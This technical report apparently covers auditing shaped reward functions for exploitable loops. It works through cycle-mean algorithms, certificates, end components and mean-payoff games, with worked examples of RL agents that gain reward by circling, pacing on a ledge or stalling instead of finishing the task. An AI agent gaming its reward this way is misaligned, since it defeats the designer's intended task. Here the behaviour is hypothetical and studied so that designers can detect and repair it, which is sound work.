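To find the loop that pays best per step, the auditor needs the maximum cycle mean. Karp (1978) gave a formula for the minimum, and reversing the signs gives the maximum. Choose a source state in the component, and let Tₖ(v) be the highest total reward of any walk from the source to v with exactly k steps. Walks may repeat states. Each row of the table follows from the one before it:

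Tₖ₊₁(v) = the largest value of Tₖ(u) + r(u, v) over all arrows into v

With B as the source, the table is as follows. A dash means that no walk of that length exists.

| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | −1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

For example, the agent can enter B on step 3 from A, for a total reward of −3 + 2 = −1, or from D, for a total of 4 − 1 = 3, so the entry is the larger total, 3. The table stops at n steps, here four, because a walk of n steps in a graph with n states must repeat a state and so contains a cycle.

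Karp's formula for the maximum mean λ, in the form that *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) uses, is

λ = max over v of min over k < n of [Tₙ(v) − Tₖ(v)] / (n − k)

For each state, this compares the last row with each earlier entry in the same column, skipping the dashes:

| State | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
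| C | – | 1 | – | 2 | 1 |
| D | – | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

The largest number in the final column is 1, which is the mean of B→C→D→B.

The proof of the formula can assume that the best cycle mean is 0, because subtracting the same amount from every reward lowers each cycle mean and each fraction by that amount. No cycle then has a positive total reward, so some best walk to v has fewer than n steps, and Tₙ(v) cannot exceed the largest earlier entry in its column. The smallest fraction for v is therefore at most 0.

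For some state it is exactly 0. A best walk to a state s on a cycle with total 0 can be extended around the cycle until step n. The extended walk stops at some state x, and its total is the highest possible for x. If a better walk to x existed, continuing it around the cycle to s would beat the best walk to s, which is impossible.

Tracing the winning walk backward recovers the cycle. The four-step walk to C with total 4 is B→C→D→B→C, which contains the loop B→C→D→B. Any cycle on the winning walk has the best mean. If rewards are shifted so that the best mean is 0, removing a negative cycle from the walk would leave a shorter walk to the same state with a higher total, which the formula rules out.

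Karp's table is also useful when runs have a step limit. Each entry in row k is the best undiscounted return for a run of exactly k steps, so extending the table to 20 or 100 rows shows how much an agent that tracks the time step could earn by repeating a cycle and finishing late.

### Checking the answer

The certificate theorem can confirm that no cycle has a mean above 1. Subtract 1 from every reward, which reduces each cycle's total by its number of steps. The claim is then that no cycle is positive, and Φ(A, B, C, D) = (1, 0, 0, −2) proves it:

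| Arrow | Reward − 1 | Φ(u) − Φ(v) | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B → A | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| B → C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C → D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D → B | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| C → A | −5 | −1 | 4 |

The slack is never negative, so the certificate is valid. B→C→D→B uses only arrows with zero slack, so its mean is exactly 1. Any other cycle earns less than it would at a mean of 1, and the difference is the total slack along it. For example, A→B→A would earn 2 in two steps at a mean of 1, but its total slack is 1, so it earns only 1. The best cycles are always exactly the ones made of zero-slack arrows, so the auditor can find all of them this way, even when several tie for the highest mean.

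The number λ is also the extra penalty per step that would make the best loop break even. A penalty slightly above 1 would make every cycle in this graph lose reward, and a penalty slightly above 0.5 would do the same in the corridor.

The subtraction gives another way to find λ, which *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) credits to Lawler. Each step of the search subtracts a guessed mean from every reward and tests for a positive cycle. If there is one, the guess was too low. If the rewards are whole numbers, two different cycle means differ by at least 1/n², so the search can stop once the remaining range is smaller than that. For 1,000 states and rewards between −100 and 100, this takes about 28 tests. *Negative-Weight Single-Source Shortest Paths in Near-Linear Time* (2023) builds on fast negative-cycle tests to find the best cycle mean in nearly linear time for whole-number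 rewards.

### Howard's policy iteration

Howard's algorithm, from 1960, works with policies instead of walks. In a graph with certain transitions, a policy picks one arrow out of each state, so the agent follows a path into a cycle and stays there. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025), in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, describe the steps:

1. Start with any policy. For each state, find the cycle that the policy leads to and the mean of that cycle.
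2. Choose one state on each cycle as a reference point. Give every state a potential, which is the sum of (reward − cycle mean) along the policy's path to the reference point.
3. At each state, switch to the arrow that leads to the cycle with the highest mean. If several arrows tie, choose the one with the highest value of reward − mean + potential of the next state. Keep the current arrow if nothing beats it.
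4. Repeat until no state switches.

Suppose the first policy goes to A from both B and C.

| Round | From B | From C | Mean | Potentials of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.5 | 0, −1.5, −4.5, −3 |
| 2 | A | D | 0.5 | 0, −1.5, −0.5, −3 |
| 3 | C | D | 1 | 1, 0, 0, −2 |

In round 1, going from C to D scores 3 − 0.5 − 3 = −0.5, compared with −4.5 for going to A, so C switches to D. B doesn't switch yet because C's potential is still low. Once C's potential has risen to −0.5, going from B to C scores 0 and going to A scores −1.5, so B switches to C. Nothing improves in round 3, so the algorithm stops.

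The final potentials are the certificate from the previous table because the algorithm stops when no arrow would raise a state's score. In a graph with a single component, this condition is the certificate's inequality with λ subtracted from every reward.

Howard's algorithm usually finishes in few rounds, and researchers long suspected that the number of rounds never exceeds the number of arrows in the graph. Zhong and Ye (2026) disproved this in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. They built graphs on which the algorithm works through loops like a binary counter, with each new loop only slightly better than the last. On one of these graphs, with 880 states and 2,860 arrows, the algorithm runs for more than six million rounds before any state reaches half of its optimal mean.

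I doubt this matters much for audits. In these graphs the first loop has a mean of 0 and the next is positive, so an auditor who only wants to know whether a profitable loop exists could stop there. The slow cases also require very precise rewards. Zhong and Ye prove that if the rewards are whole numbers from 0 up to some limit R, the number of rounds is at most proportional to n³R. They also show that a variant that switches only the state with the largest improvement in each round always finishes in polynomial time.

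### Which algorithm to use

The table summarizes the worst-case times for n states and m arrows.

| Method | What it finds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Component search | States that can lie on a cycle | O(m + n) |
| Bellman–Ford | Some positive cycle, or a certificate | O(mn) |
| Karp | Cycle with the highest mean | O(mn) |
| Young, Tarjan and Orlin | Cycle with the highest mean | O(mn + n² log n) |
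| Howard | Cycle with the highest mean, and potentials | Exponential, but usually fast |

*Discovering Interesting Cycles in Directed Graphs* (2019) uses Karp's algorithm, partly because it is easy to implement. The algorithm's main drawback is that it can't finish early on easy graphs, because it always has to fill in the whole table. Young, Tarjan and Orlin's method has a slightly worse bound, but Maji and Koh (2022), in *A Scalable, Memory-Efficient Algorithm for Minimum Cycle Mean Calculation in Directed Graphs*, note that others have reported it to be the fastest in practice, though it uses more memory. Ugav's *Class MinimumMeanCycleHoward* documents a ready-made Java version of Howard's algorithm.

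For a 100-by-100 grid with four moves per square, mn is about 400 million, which an ordinary computer can handle in seconds. For a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, it is about 4 trillion, and Karp's full table would have a trillion entries. Graphs too large to store need different methods.

Rounding can also cause false alarms. A potential-based bonus with values like 0.1 may appear to earn a tiny amount on each lap, only because computers store such numbers inexactly. *An experimental study of minimum mean cycle algorithms* mentions several ways of handling precision. The simplest for an auditor is to multiply all the rewards by a common factor that makes them whole numbers.

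### Auditing a bonus

An audit should keep the task reward and each bonus term in separate columns, because a combined total can show that a loop pays but not why. Suppose the rewards in the four-state graph consist of a penalty of 1 for every step, which belongs to the task, and a designer's bonus:

| Arrow | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| B → A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
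| B → C | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| C → D | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| D → B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C → A | −1 | −3 | −4 |

The first test considers only the bonus. All three cycles have positive bonuses: 3 for A→B→A, 6 for B→C→D→B and 2 for A→B→C→A. A positive bonus around a cycle means that the bonus is not potential-based in the undiscounted sense, and that only the task's penalties prevent the agent from exploiting it. If someone later lowers the penalties, the cycle may become profitable.

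The auditor can check whether a bonus is exactly potential-based without searching for cycles. Within a component, the auditor builds the potentials as in the proof of the zero-sum rule, by adding up bonuses along paths from one state, and then checks every remaining arrow against them. Arrows between components need the same check.

The second test uses the task reward plus the bonus, since the agent trains on their sum. The cycle A→B→C→A now totals −1, so it is no longer profitable, while the other two remain positive. Testing the task reward alone is also worthwhile, because the loop may come from the task reward itself, as it did in the boat race.

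If the bonus and the task reward each pass, their sum passes too, because each cycle's total is the sum of two numbers that are at most zero. Adding the two certificates gives a certificate for the sum. A team with dozens of bonus terms can therefore certify each term separately, and only has to certify the new term when it adds one. The sum can also pass when a term fails by itself, since a penalty may make that term harmless.

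The third test looks for cycles that avoid the goal. Suppose the agent can step from D to Goal for a reward of 50, and Goal then sends it back to A for no reward. The cycle through Goal earns 56 in five steps, a mean of 11.2. Karp's algorithm returns only this cycle, which is the one the designer wants. Deleting Goal and running the algorithm again finds B→C→D→B, with a mean of 1. Because 1 is less than 11.2, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would still finish the task each time. If Goal ended the run instead of sending the agent back to A, an agent that maximizes its undiscounted total reward would keep repeating B→C→D→B and never finish.

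A task like the patrol robot's has several checkpoints to visit rather than one goal, so the auditor can delete one checkpoint at a time from the graph and look for positive cycles in what remains. Any such cycle earns reward while skipping the deleted checkpoint. For example, a robot can earn reward by repeatedly stepping on and off one checkpoint without visiting the others.

Once a test finds a loop, the auditor can add up each column around it to see which terms make it profitable. On B→C→D→B, the task reward contributes −3 and the bonus 6, of which 4 comes from the arrow C→D. Removing 3 points from that arrow brings the loop's total to zero. But A→B→A still earns 1 per lap, so the auditor has to rerun the tests after every repair until they produce a certificate.

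### When the agent discounts

With γ below 1, these tests can raise false alarms and miss real problems. They would flag the corridor's loop at γ = 0.95, where the optimal agent ignores it, and miss a loop whose rewards sum to zero but which an agent prefers to a task with early penalties. The cycle mean also ignores the order of rewards within a lap, which affects the discounted return. Zhong and Ye's slow discounted examples include loops that have the same mean and differ only in when the rewards arrive.

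The right test is therefore to solve the discounted problem and see which cycle the optimal policy enters from each starting state. If that cycle is the goal's resting state or a lap the designer intended, no loop is exploitable from that starting state. Otherwise, the cycle is the loop an optimal agent would exploit.

Value iteration is a simple way to solve the problem. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the highest reward + γ × (value of the next state) over the available arrows. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so at γ = 0.99 it takes nearly 700 passes to make the error a thousand times smaller. *Improved Combinatorial Algorithms for Discounted Payoff Games* (Andersson, 2006) gives an exact algorithm that runs in O(mn²) time whatever the discount factor. A second algorithm, slower by a factor of log m, allows a different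 discount on each arrow, which would suit environments where some actions take longer than others. Andersson designed both as components for solving games in which an opponent makes some of the moves.

In the four-state graph, suppose that entering Goal from D earns 50 and ends the run. Circling from D forever is worth

(−1 + γ + 3γ²) / (1 − γ³)

This is about 8.6 at γ = 0.9 and 98.7 at γ = 0.99. The agent therefore finishes at 0.9 and circles at 0.99.

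The discounted problem has a certificate as well. If a number V(u) for each state satisfies

V(u) ≥ r(u, v) + γV(v)

on every arrow, then no route from u is worth more than V(u). With γ = 1, this is the inequality from the certificate theorem. To prove that an agent will want to finish, let V be the value of walking to the goal from each state, and check every arrow. At γ = 0.9, the values for A, B, C and D are 41.78, 44.2, 48 and 50, and all the arrows pass. At γ = 0.99 they are 54.45, 52.98, 52.5 and 50, and the arrow from D to B fails, because turning back is worth −1 + 0.99 × 52.98 = 51.45. The failed arrow is the one where the agent would leave the intended route.

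## Loops when outcomes are random

Bellman–Ford and Karp's algorithm assume that the agent chooses every arrow it follows. In most MDPs, the agent chooses only an action, and the arrow it then follows is selected at random from several. The agent may therefore be unable to follow a positive cycle in the graph reliably.

Sometimes a cycle yields a net gain only when the agent is lucky. For example, a slot machine might take 1 point per play and return 5 points one time in ten. A win is an arrow from the machine back to itself with a reward of 4, so Bellman–Ford finds a positive cycle, even though the agent loses half a point per play on average. Using each action's expected reward instead of the rewards on single arrows removes this false alarm.

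A random event can also remove the agent from a cycle permanently. For example, suppose the corridor keeps its original bonus of 1 for each step forward but has two hazards. The floor at S0 is slippery, so a normal step forward works only 80 percent of the time. The agent can creep forward instead, which always works but carries a penalty of 0.2. S2 is a ledge, and an agent that steps back from it falls with probability 0.01, which ends the run.

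| State | Action | Next state | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Step | S1 (0.8) or S0 (0.2) | 0.8 |
| S0 | Creep | S1 | 0.8 |
| S1 | Back | S0 | 0 |
| S1 | Forward | S2 | 1 |
| S2 | Back | S1 (0.99) or Fallen (0.01) | 0 |
| S2 | Enter | Goal | 11 |

The agent can move back and forth between S0 and S1 forever, but not between S1 and S2, because it will eventually fall.

### End components

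Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, define an end component as a set of states T and a set of actions A that meet two conditions:

- No action in A, taken in a state of T, can lead outside T.
- The agent can get from any state in T to any other using only actions in A.

S0 and S1 form an end component with the actions "step", "creep" and "back". S1 and S2 do not, because the only way back from S2 might lead to Fallen. Goal and Fallen are end components of one state each, since a finished agent stays where it is.

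End components matter because, whatever policy the agent follows, a run eventually settles in one with probability 1. If the agent kept taking an action with even a small chance of leaving a set of states, it would eventually leave. The states and actions it uses forever therefore can't include such an action.

Two end components that share a state combine into a larger one. Each state thus belongs to at most one *maximal end component* (MEC), meaning one that is not part of any larger end component. The basic algorithm for finding MECs, which *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) sets out, alternates between splitting and deleting:

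1. Split the graph into strongly connected components.
2. In each component, delete every action that might lead outside it, and every state that has no actions left.
3. If step 2 deleted anything, split what remains and repeat. A component that loses nothing is a MEC.

In the corridor, S0, S1 and S2 start as one component. Both actions at S2 might leave it, so the algorithm deletes them and then S2 itself. "Forward" at S1 now leads outside the component, so the algorithm deletes it too. S0 and S1 remain with their other actions, and nothing more needs deleting.

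Repeating the split many times is slow on large graphs. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) reduced the time to O(n²) for n states. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) gives a randomized method whose expected time is nearly proportional to the number of arrows. The method updates the components after each deletion rather than recomputing them from scratch.

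### The best average in a component

Within a MEC, the agent can reach every state from every other with certainty, so the best long-run average reward is the same wherever it starts. A linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, can calculate this average. It has one variable x(s, a) for each state and action in the MEC:

Maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

- Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′
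- Σ x(s, a) = 1
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

The term r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The variable x(s, a) is the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in s and takes a. The first constraint requires the agent to enter each state as often as it leaves. The second makes the fractions add up to 1.

For S0 and S1, the solution is 5/9 for stepping at S0, 4/9 for going back at S1, and 0 for creeping. The average reward is 5/9 × 0.8, or about 0.44 per step. Creeping would give only 0.4.

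Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. In this case the dual finds the smallest number g for which some potential h satisfies

g + h(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

for every state and action. This is the certificate from the deterministic case, with g subtracted from every reward and the next state's potential replaced by its expected value. With g = 4/9, h(S0) = 0 and h(S1) = −4/9, anyone can confirm in three lines of arithmetic that no policy inside this MEC averages more than 4/9.

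Policy iteration reaches the same answer. If the first policy creeps at S0 and goes back at S1, its average is 0.4 and its potentials are 0 and −0.4. With those potentials, stepping scores 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0.48 and creeping scores 0.4, so the agent switches to stepping. Solving the equations again gives an average of 4/9, and no further switch improves it.

A program can also use value iteration without discounting. Each state's gain per round then approaches the average. In the original corridor, however, the gain at S0 from pacing to S1 and back alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Adding a small chance of standing still on each step, and adjusting the rewards to match, prevents this. Ashok and colleagues show that a program can then safely stop when all states in a MEC have nearly equal gains, but not just because the gains have stopped changing. In their two-state counterexample, each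 state's gain is the same in the first two rounds, yet one state's gain is still 10 percent too low.

For a whole MDP, the best average from a state s combines the MECs:

v(s) = max over policies of Σ (probability of staying in M forever) × v(M)

where the sum runs over all MECs M, and v(M) is the best average inside M. An auditor should look at each v(M) separately, because this sum can hide a loop. In one example from Ashok and colleagues, the MEC with the highest average is one that the agent reaches at most once in 1,000 runs. One of their algorithms saves time by leaving such a MEC unexplored. That makes sense for estimating average performance, but an audit would miss a loop that traps every agent that gets there.

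### The leaking loop

Suppose the designer finds the loop between S0 and S1 and removes the bonus for moving from S0 to S1. The best average in every MEC is now zero, so the corridor passes a test based on average reward.

However, the loop between S1 and S2 is still there. A lap from S1 earns 1 and ends the run with probability 0.01. If V is the expected total from lapping until the agent falls, then

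V = 1 + 0.99V

which gives V = 100. This is ten times the task reward of 10 for reaching Goal. Even with the remaining bonuses, walking from S1 to Goal earns only 12, so an agent that maximizes its expected total paces on the ledge until it falls off. The average test misses this because a finite total, spread over an endless run, averages to zero.

The problem would also be easy to miss in training logs, because every run ends in a fall, though about half last for 69 laps or more. Making the ledge more dangerous would fix the incentive only if the chance of falling exceeded 1 in 12.

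To catch leaking loops, the auditor can calculate the highest expected total reward from each state. This is the smallest V, with V = 0 at Goal and Fallen, that satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every action. In the corridor, V is 100 at S0 and S1, and 99 at S2. These numbers are also a valid potential h in the certificate for g = 0. An auditor who reads only g sees a harmless average of zero, while the potentials in the same certificate reveal the 100 points.

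The word "smallest" matters because more than one set of values makes every state's value equal to that of its best action. The agent can move between S0 and S1 without penalty, so any high value for one justifies the same value for the other. For example, setting both to 1,000 and S2 to 990 also meets the condition. One remedy is to merge each MEC into a single state before solving, as Ashok and colleagues do.

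An undiscounted audit therefore needs an average-reward test followed by an expected-total test. If any MEC has a positive average reward, the expected total is infinite from every state that can reach it, which may hide leaking loops elsewhere. Once no MEC has a positive average, the expected total can reveal those loops.

An agent can still exploit an MEC whose average reward is exactly zero if the rewards inside it are random. Suppose the slot machine were fair and the agent could walk away at any time. The agent could play until it was 100 points ahead, which would eventually happen with probability 1, and then leave. This requires remembering its winnings, so an agent that sees only the current state can't do it.

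With γ below 1, solving the discounted problem covers both kinds of loop. From S2 at γ = 0.99, pacing on the ledge is worth about 33, compared with 49.75 without the risk of falling. Entering Goal is worth 11. The risk only slightly raises the discount factor at which pacing becomes better than entering Goal, from 0.956 to about 0.961.

### What model checkers can compute

Auditors can use a probabilistic model checker instead of writing these algorithms themselves. It takes a description of an MDP and computes quantities such as the highest expected reward before the run ends. PRISM and Storm are widely used model checkers. Ashok and colleagues implemented their average-reward algorithms as a PRISM package and compared them with MultiGain, which uses linear programming. With a limit of one hour and 8 GB of memory, their algorithms were much faster on nearly every model.

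*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the model checker Storm on a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. From a model with 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, Storm calculates that the game lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average, depending on how the players choose their fruit. If a designer gave an agent a bonus for each round, the agent could therefore prolong the game by only about 1.4 rounds on average by stalling.

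Storm can also return the best policy for one objective and then evaluate it against a different objective. In the fruit game, the policy that is best for winning picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy aimed at picking cherries. An auditor could use the same feature to find the policy with the highest shaped reward and then calculate how often it finishes the task, which would be never in the ledge example.

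Transition probabilities are often estimates, and Storm accepts intervals instead of exact values. When Volk and colleagues let each probability of the die vary by 1/36 in either direction, the best chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. An audit is concerned with the end of the range that favours the agent. If the chance of falling from the ledge is between 0.5 and 2 percent, the loop could be worth as much as 200.

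Three details can trip up an auditor:

- **Penalties.** Volk and colleagues define rewards as non-negative. For an average, the auditor can add a constant to every reward and subtract it from the answer. For a total, this would favour long runs. With a fixed policy, the auditor can calculate bonuses and penalties separately and subtract.
- **Runs that never end.** By convention, these tools treat the reward before reaching a target as infinite if the agent might never reach it. Standing still for no reward can therefore look like an infinitely profitable loop.
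- **Precision.** With a tolerance of 0.1 instead of Storm's default of one millionth, the best chance of winning the fruit game came out as 0.58 rather than 0.63.

Model size is the main limit. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists running out of computing resources as one of three possible results of a check. But Storm can compress some models. It can store the fruit game's transitions as a diagram with 946 nodes, and it can shrink the game by 95 percent by merging states that behave alike.

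### Speed and exact solutions

Policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds on graphs with random transitions as well as on deterministic ones. Zhong and Ye credit Fearnley (2010) with proving the random case for Howard's version on average-reward MDPs. With random transitions, the slowdown doesn't even depend on very precise rewards. Loff and Skomra (2024), in *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games*, describe a construction by Christ and Yannakakis that stays exponentially slow after small changes to every reward.

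Discounting helps because, for any fixed discount factor γ, policy iteration needs at most a polynomial number of arithmetic operations in the number of states and actions, although the bound grows as γ approaches 1. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) gives faster exact methods that start from approximate values.

Linear programming avoids the exponential cases, and polynomial-time algorithms for it date from 1979. But the number of operations in those algorithms can grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many numbers the problem contains, and the numbers it works with must not become too long. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear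 Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, by Dadush, Koh and colleagues, still listed finding such an algorithm for all linear programs as an open question. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released one on November 24.

With the new algorithm, an auditor can solve the linear programs for average, total and discounted reward exactly, in a number of operations that doesn't depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have or on how close γ is to 1. Karp's 1978 algorithm has the same property for deterministic graphs.

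Exact answers matter most when a loop's average is so close to zero that a rounding error could hide a profitable loop or raise a false alarm. Older linear programming methods could already settle these cases exactly, so the new algorithm improves only the worst-case running time. Linear programming was the slow option in Ashok and colleagues' tests. A sensible audit would still use value iteration for most of the work, and exact methods for the few loops whose averages are too close to zero for value iteration to settle.

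## Mean-payoff games: loops against an opponent

Some loops depend on the choices of another decision-maker. A soccer robot, for example, can keep collecting its bonus for touching the ball only while no other robot takes the ball away. A mean-payoff game adds this second decision-maker to the environment graph. Solving the game gives the average reward per step that the agent can guarantee whatever the other does.

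In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) define a game in which each state belongs to one of two players, here the agent and the opponent. When play reaches a state, its owner chooses the next arrow, and play continues forever. Each arrow leads to one fixed state. The agent tries to maximize the long-run average reward per step, and the opponent tries to minimize it. The *value* of a state is this average when play starts there and both players play optimally.

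In the four-state graph from the section on known graphs, the agent had a choice at B and at C, and its best loop was B→C→D→B, with a mean of 1. Suppose the opponent now chooses at B. The opponent turns back to A, because continuing to C would let the agent complete that loop. The only arrow from A leads to B, so the route repeats A→B→A forever, and the value falls from 1 to 1/2. The opponent would do better with A→B→C→A, which has a mean of −1/3, but at C the agent would go to D rather than A.

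The value depends on which states the opponent controls:

| Opponent's states | Loop that results | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | B→C→D→B | 1 |
| B | A→B→A | 1/2 |
| C | A→B→A | 1/2 |
| B and C | A→B→C→A | −1/3 |

Blocking the best loop at a single state only diverts the agent to the second-best one. The opponent needs both B and C to make looping unprofitable.

### Who the opponent could be

*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) mentions two established uses of these games: designing controllers that must work whatever their environment does, and planning against an adversary. Neither this paper nor the others discussed below apply the games to reward shaping, so this report infers their use in a reward audit from what the games measure.

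In an audit, the opponent could be another agent. If the value is positive, the first agent can keep gaining reward by looping, whatever the other agent does. A value of zero or less is weaker evidence of safety, because it shows only that a hostile agent could stop the loop, and a teammate might let it continue. To cover that case, the auditor can treat both agents as one player and run Karp's algorithm on the whole graph. With another agent choosing at B, the best loop earns 1/2 per step if that agent is hostile and 1 if it cooperates.

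The opponent could also be an uncertain environment. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent plans for the worst case. One class of these models includes turn-based games with random transitions. The worst case here is the worst for the agent, whereas an auditor, as with the ledge, is mainly concerned with the case that favours looping. A positive game value is still useful because it means the loop yields positive reward on average in every environment the auditor considers possible.

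Finally, the opponent could be a designer who wants to know whether intervening in some states, for instance by closing a door, can block every profitable loop. The table above gives the result for the four-state graph. But an opponent who minimizes the agent's reward may also keep it from finishing the task. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that entering Goal from D earns 50 and ends the run, and that γ = 0.99. Starting from A, the agent's discounted return is 50.75 if it circles A→B→A forever and 54.45 if it reaches Goal. An opponent at B who minimizes this return would therefore keep the agent circling.

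### Why fixed choices are enough

The opponent at B can't do better by alternating between A and C, or by responding to what the agent did earlier. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1979 that each player in a mean-payoff game has an optimal *positional strategy*, which picks one arrow for each of that player's states and always uses it. When both players use positional strategies, the route enters a single cycle and stays there, so the value of a state is always the mean of some cycle.

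The idea is older than the 1979 paper. According to *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026), Gillette claimed a more general version for turn-based games in 1957. The proof was wrong, but Liggett and Lippman corrected it in 1969.

One way to prove the result is to start with discounted rewards. For any γ below 1, the values of the discounted game satisfy

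V(u) = best of r(u, v) + γV(v) over the arrows from u

where "best" means highest at the agent's states and lowest at the opponent's. Exactly one set of values satisfies this at every state. If each player always takes an arrow that attains the best value, both play the discounted game optimally with positional strategies.

A finite graph has only finitely many pairs of positional strategies, so at least one pair is optimal for discount factors γ arbitrarily close to 1. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ) times the discounted return approaches the long-run average, so neither player can improve its average by switching from this pair to another positional strategy.

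Memory doesn't help either. Once one player's choices are fixed, the other is just choosing a path through a graph, and no path has a better long-run average than the best cycle.

Turn-taking matters because optimal play can require memory when both players choose at the same time, as in an example by Gillette that Loff and Skomra mention.

### Short proofs for both answers

Positional strategies make it easy to check a claim about a game's value. Suppose someone claims that the agent can secure an average of at least 1/2 in the four-state game. They only need to specify the agent's choice at C, which is to go to D. Anyone can then delete the arrow from C to A and find the lowest mean among the remaining cycles. Those cycles have means of 1/2 and 1, so the claim is correct.

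To show that the agent can't secure more than 1/2, we only need the opponent's choice to go from B to A. Deleting the arrow from B to C leaves only the cycle A→B→A, which has a mean of 1/2. On a larger graph, Karp's algorithm does both checks in polynomial time.

The question "Is the value at least x?" is in both NP and coNP. This means that whether the answer is yes or no, it has a short proof that can be checked quickly. This doesn't by itself provide a fast way to find the strategies. If each player has two choices at each of 50 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ pairs of positional strategies to consider.

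An auditor also can't confirm that a strategy is optimal by testing it against only one optimal opponent. If the opponent always turns back at B, the agent gets the same average whether it goes from C to D or from C to A, because both routes end in the same loop. But if the agent always goes from C to A, the opponent can lower the average to −1/3 by going from B to C instead. Dorfman and Zwick make the same point with a two-state game, showing that a best reply to an optimal strategy is not always optimal.

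### Value iteration

In 1996, Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson published an algorithm that solves the game for a growing number of steps. Let Tₖ(u) be the total reward if the players start at u and play for exactly k steps. The next row of the table follows from the previous one:

Tₖ₊₁(u) = best of r(u, v) + Tₖ(v) over the arrows from u

In the four-state game, the next entry for A is 2 + Tₖ(B), and the next entry for D is −1 + Tₖ(B). At B, the opponent chooses the smaller of −1 + Tₖ(A) and 1 + Tₖ(C). At C, the agent chooses the larger of 3 + Tₖ(D) and −4 + Tₖ(A).

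| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

From the second step on, every entry rises by 1 every two steps. After 100 steps, the entries are 50, 50, 51 and 47. Dividing by 100 gives 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.47, all close to the true value of 1/2.

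If the rewards are whole numbers, the algorithm can turn these estimates into exact values, because different cycle means are at least 1/n² apart. If no reward is larger than W in absolute value, the error after k steps is at most proportional to nW/k. After a number of steps proportional to n³W, the error is therefore small enough to identify the exact cycle mean. Each step goes through all m arrows, so the total time is O(mn³W).

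An auditor who only needs to know whether the value is positive can stop sooner, after a number of steps proportional to n²W. This is enough because a cycle has at most n steps, so any nonzero value is at least 1/n from zero.

These running times are *pseudopolynomial*, meaning polynomial in the size of the rewards but not in the number of digits needed to write them. If someone changes a bonus from 1 to 1.001, the auditor has to multiply every reward by 1,000 to get whole numbers, which raises the bound on the number of steps by the same factor.

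### Energy games and their certificates

A closely related game, the *energy game*, replaces the long-run average with a running total, which one player tries to keep within some limit forever. *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026) uses a version in which the agent tries to push its total as high as possible at some point, and the opponent tries to prevent this. Let Φ(u) be the highest total the agent can force from u, counting the start as 0. If the mean-payoff value of u is positive, the agent can keep increasing its total, so Φ(u) is infinite. Otherwise, Φ(u) is finite.

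When Φ is finite everywhere, it is a certificate much like the one for graphs without an opponent. The condition is again

r(u, v) ≤ Φ(u) − Φ(v)

This must hold for every arrow at the agent's states, but for at least one arrow at each of the opponent's states, because the opponent can choose that arrow every time. If it does, every remaining cycle has a total of at most zero.

In 2011, Luboš Brim and colleagues published an algorithm that finds Φ by starting from zero everywhere and raising it wherever the condition fails. If Φ is finite at a state, it can't exceed nW, so the algorithm sets Φ to infinity at any state where it goes above this limit. To check that the value of the four-state game is at most 1/2, we subtract 1/2 from every reward. The algorithm then raises Φ to 3/2 at A and 5/2 at C, and stops because the condition holds everywhere.

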